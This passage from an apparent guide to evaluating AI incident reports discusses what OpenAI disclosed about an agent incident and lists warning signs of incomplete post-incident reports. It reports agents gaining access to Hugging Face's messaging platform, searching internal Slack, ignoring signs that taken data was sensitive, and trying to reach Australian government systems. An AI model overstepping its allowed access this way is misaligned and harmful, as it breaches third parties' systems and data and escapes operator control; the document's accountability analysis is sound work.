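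Quotations also have drawbacks. With more than a thousand agents to choose from, a writer can find a quotation to support almost any account of their motives, and the most alarming one will probably make the headlines. OpenAI could also reasonably leave the quotations to METR, which had read the transcripts independently and published on the same day. The staff on a small on-call team may be easy to identify even without names, and several states were already investigating.

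These reasons justify withholding attack code, credentials and details of Hugging Face's systems, but not the prompt. The prompt templates are public, so OpenAI could have named the one it used and described any changes. It could also have given the dates of its repairs and summarised, without identifying anyone, why staff let the test continue.

Leaving out details also has a downside when outsiders can find them anyway. Swarm traces reported that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and ignored warning signs that the data they were taking was sensitive. OpenAI had disclosed only that agents gained access to Hugging Face's messaging platform. It could have described each behaviour in one sentence without helping an attacker.

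### Signs of a poor report

A reader can check for most of these in a few minutes:

- **No dates in the future.** Search the action plan for a date later than the day of publication. If there isn't one, no unfinished repair has a deadline.
- **Small words in place of numbers.** "Limited", "brief" and "a small number" are acceptable on the first day but suspicious a month later.
- **A timeline without people.** If every entry describes an agent or a machine, the writer has probably left out the decisions that staff made.
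- **Causes that all lie elsewhere.** A company that blames only the model, a supplier or bad luck has probably not examined its own choices.
- **Reassurance without a source.** The writer claims "no evidence of misuse" without naming the records that staff searched.
- **A victim who knows more.** Compare the operator's report with the victim's. If losses appear only in the victim's, ask the operator why.
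- **Nothing left unknown.** Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours using public data to examine other activity by OpenAI's agents, including attempts to reach Australian government systems. They wrote that erased or inaccessible records made it impossible to rule out access to sensitive data. Most investigations of agents run into a limit like this, so a report that admits none is probably incomplete.
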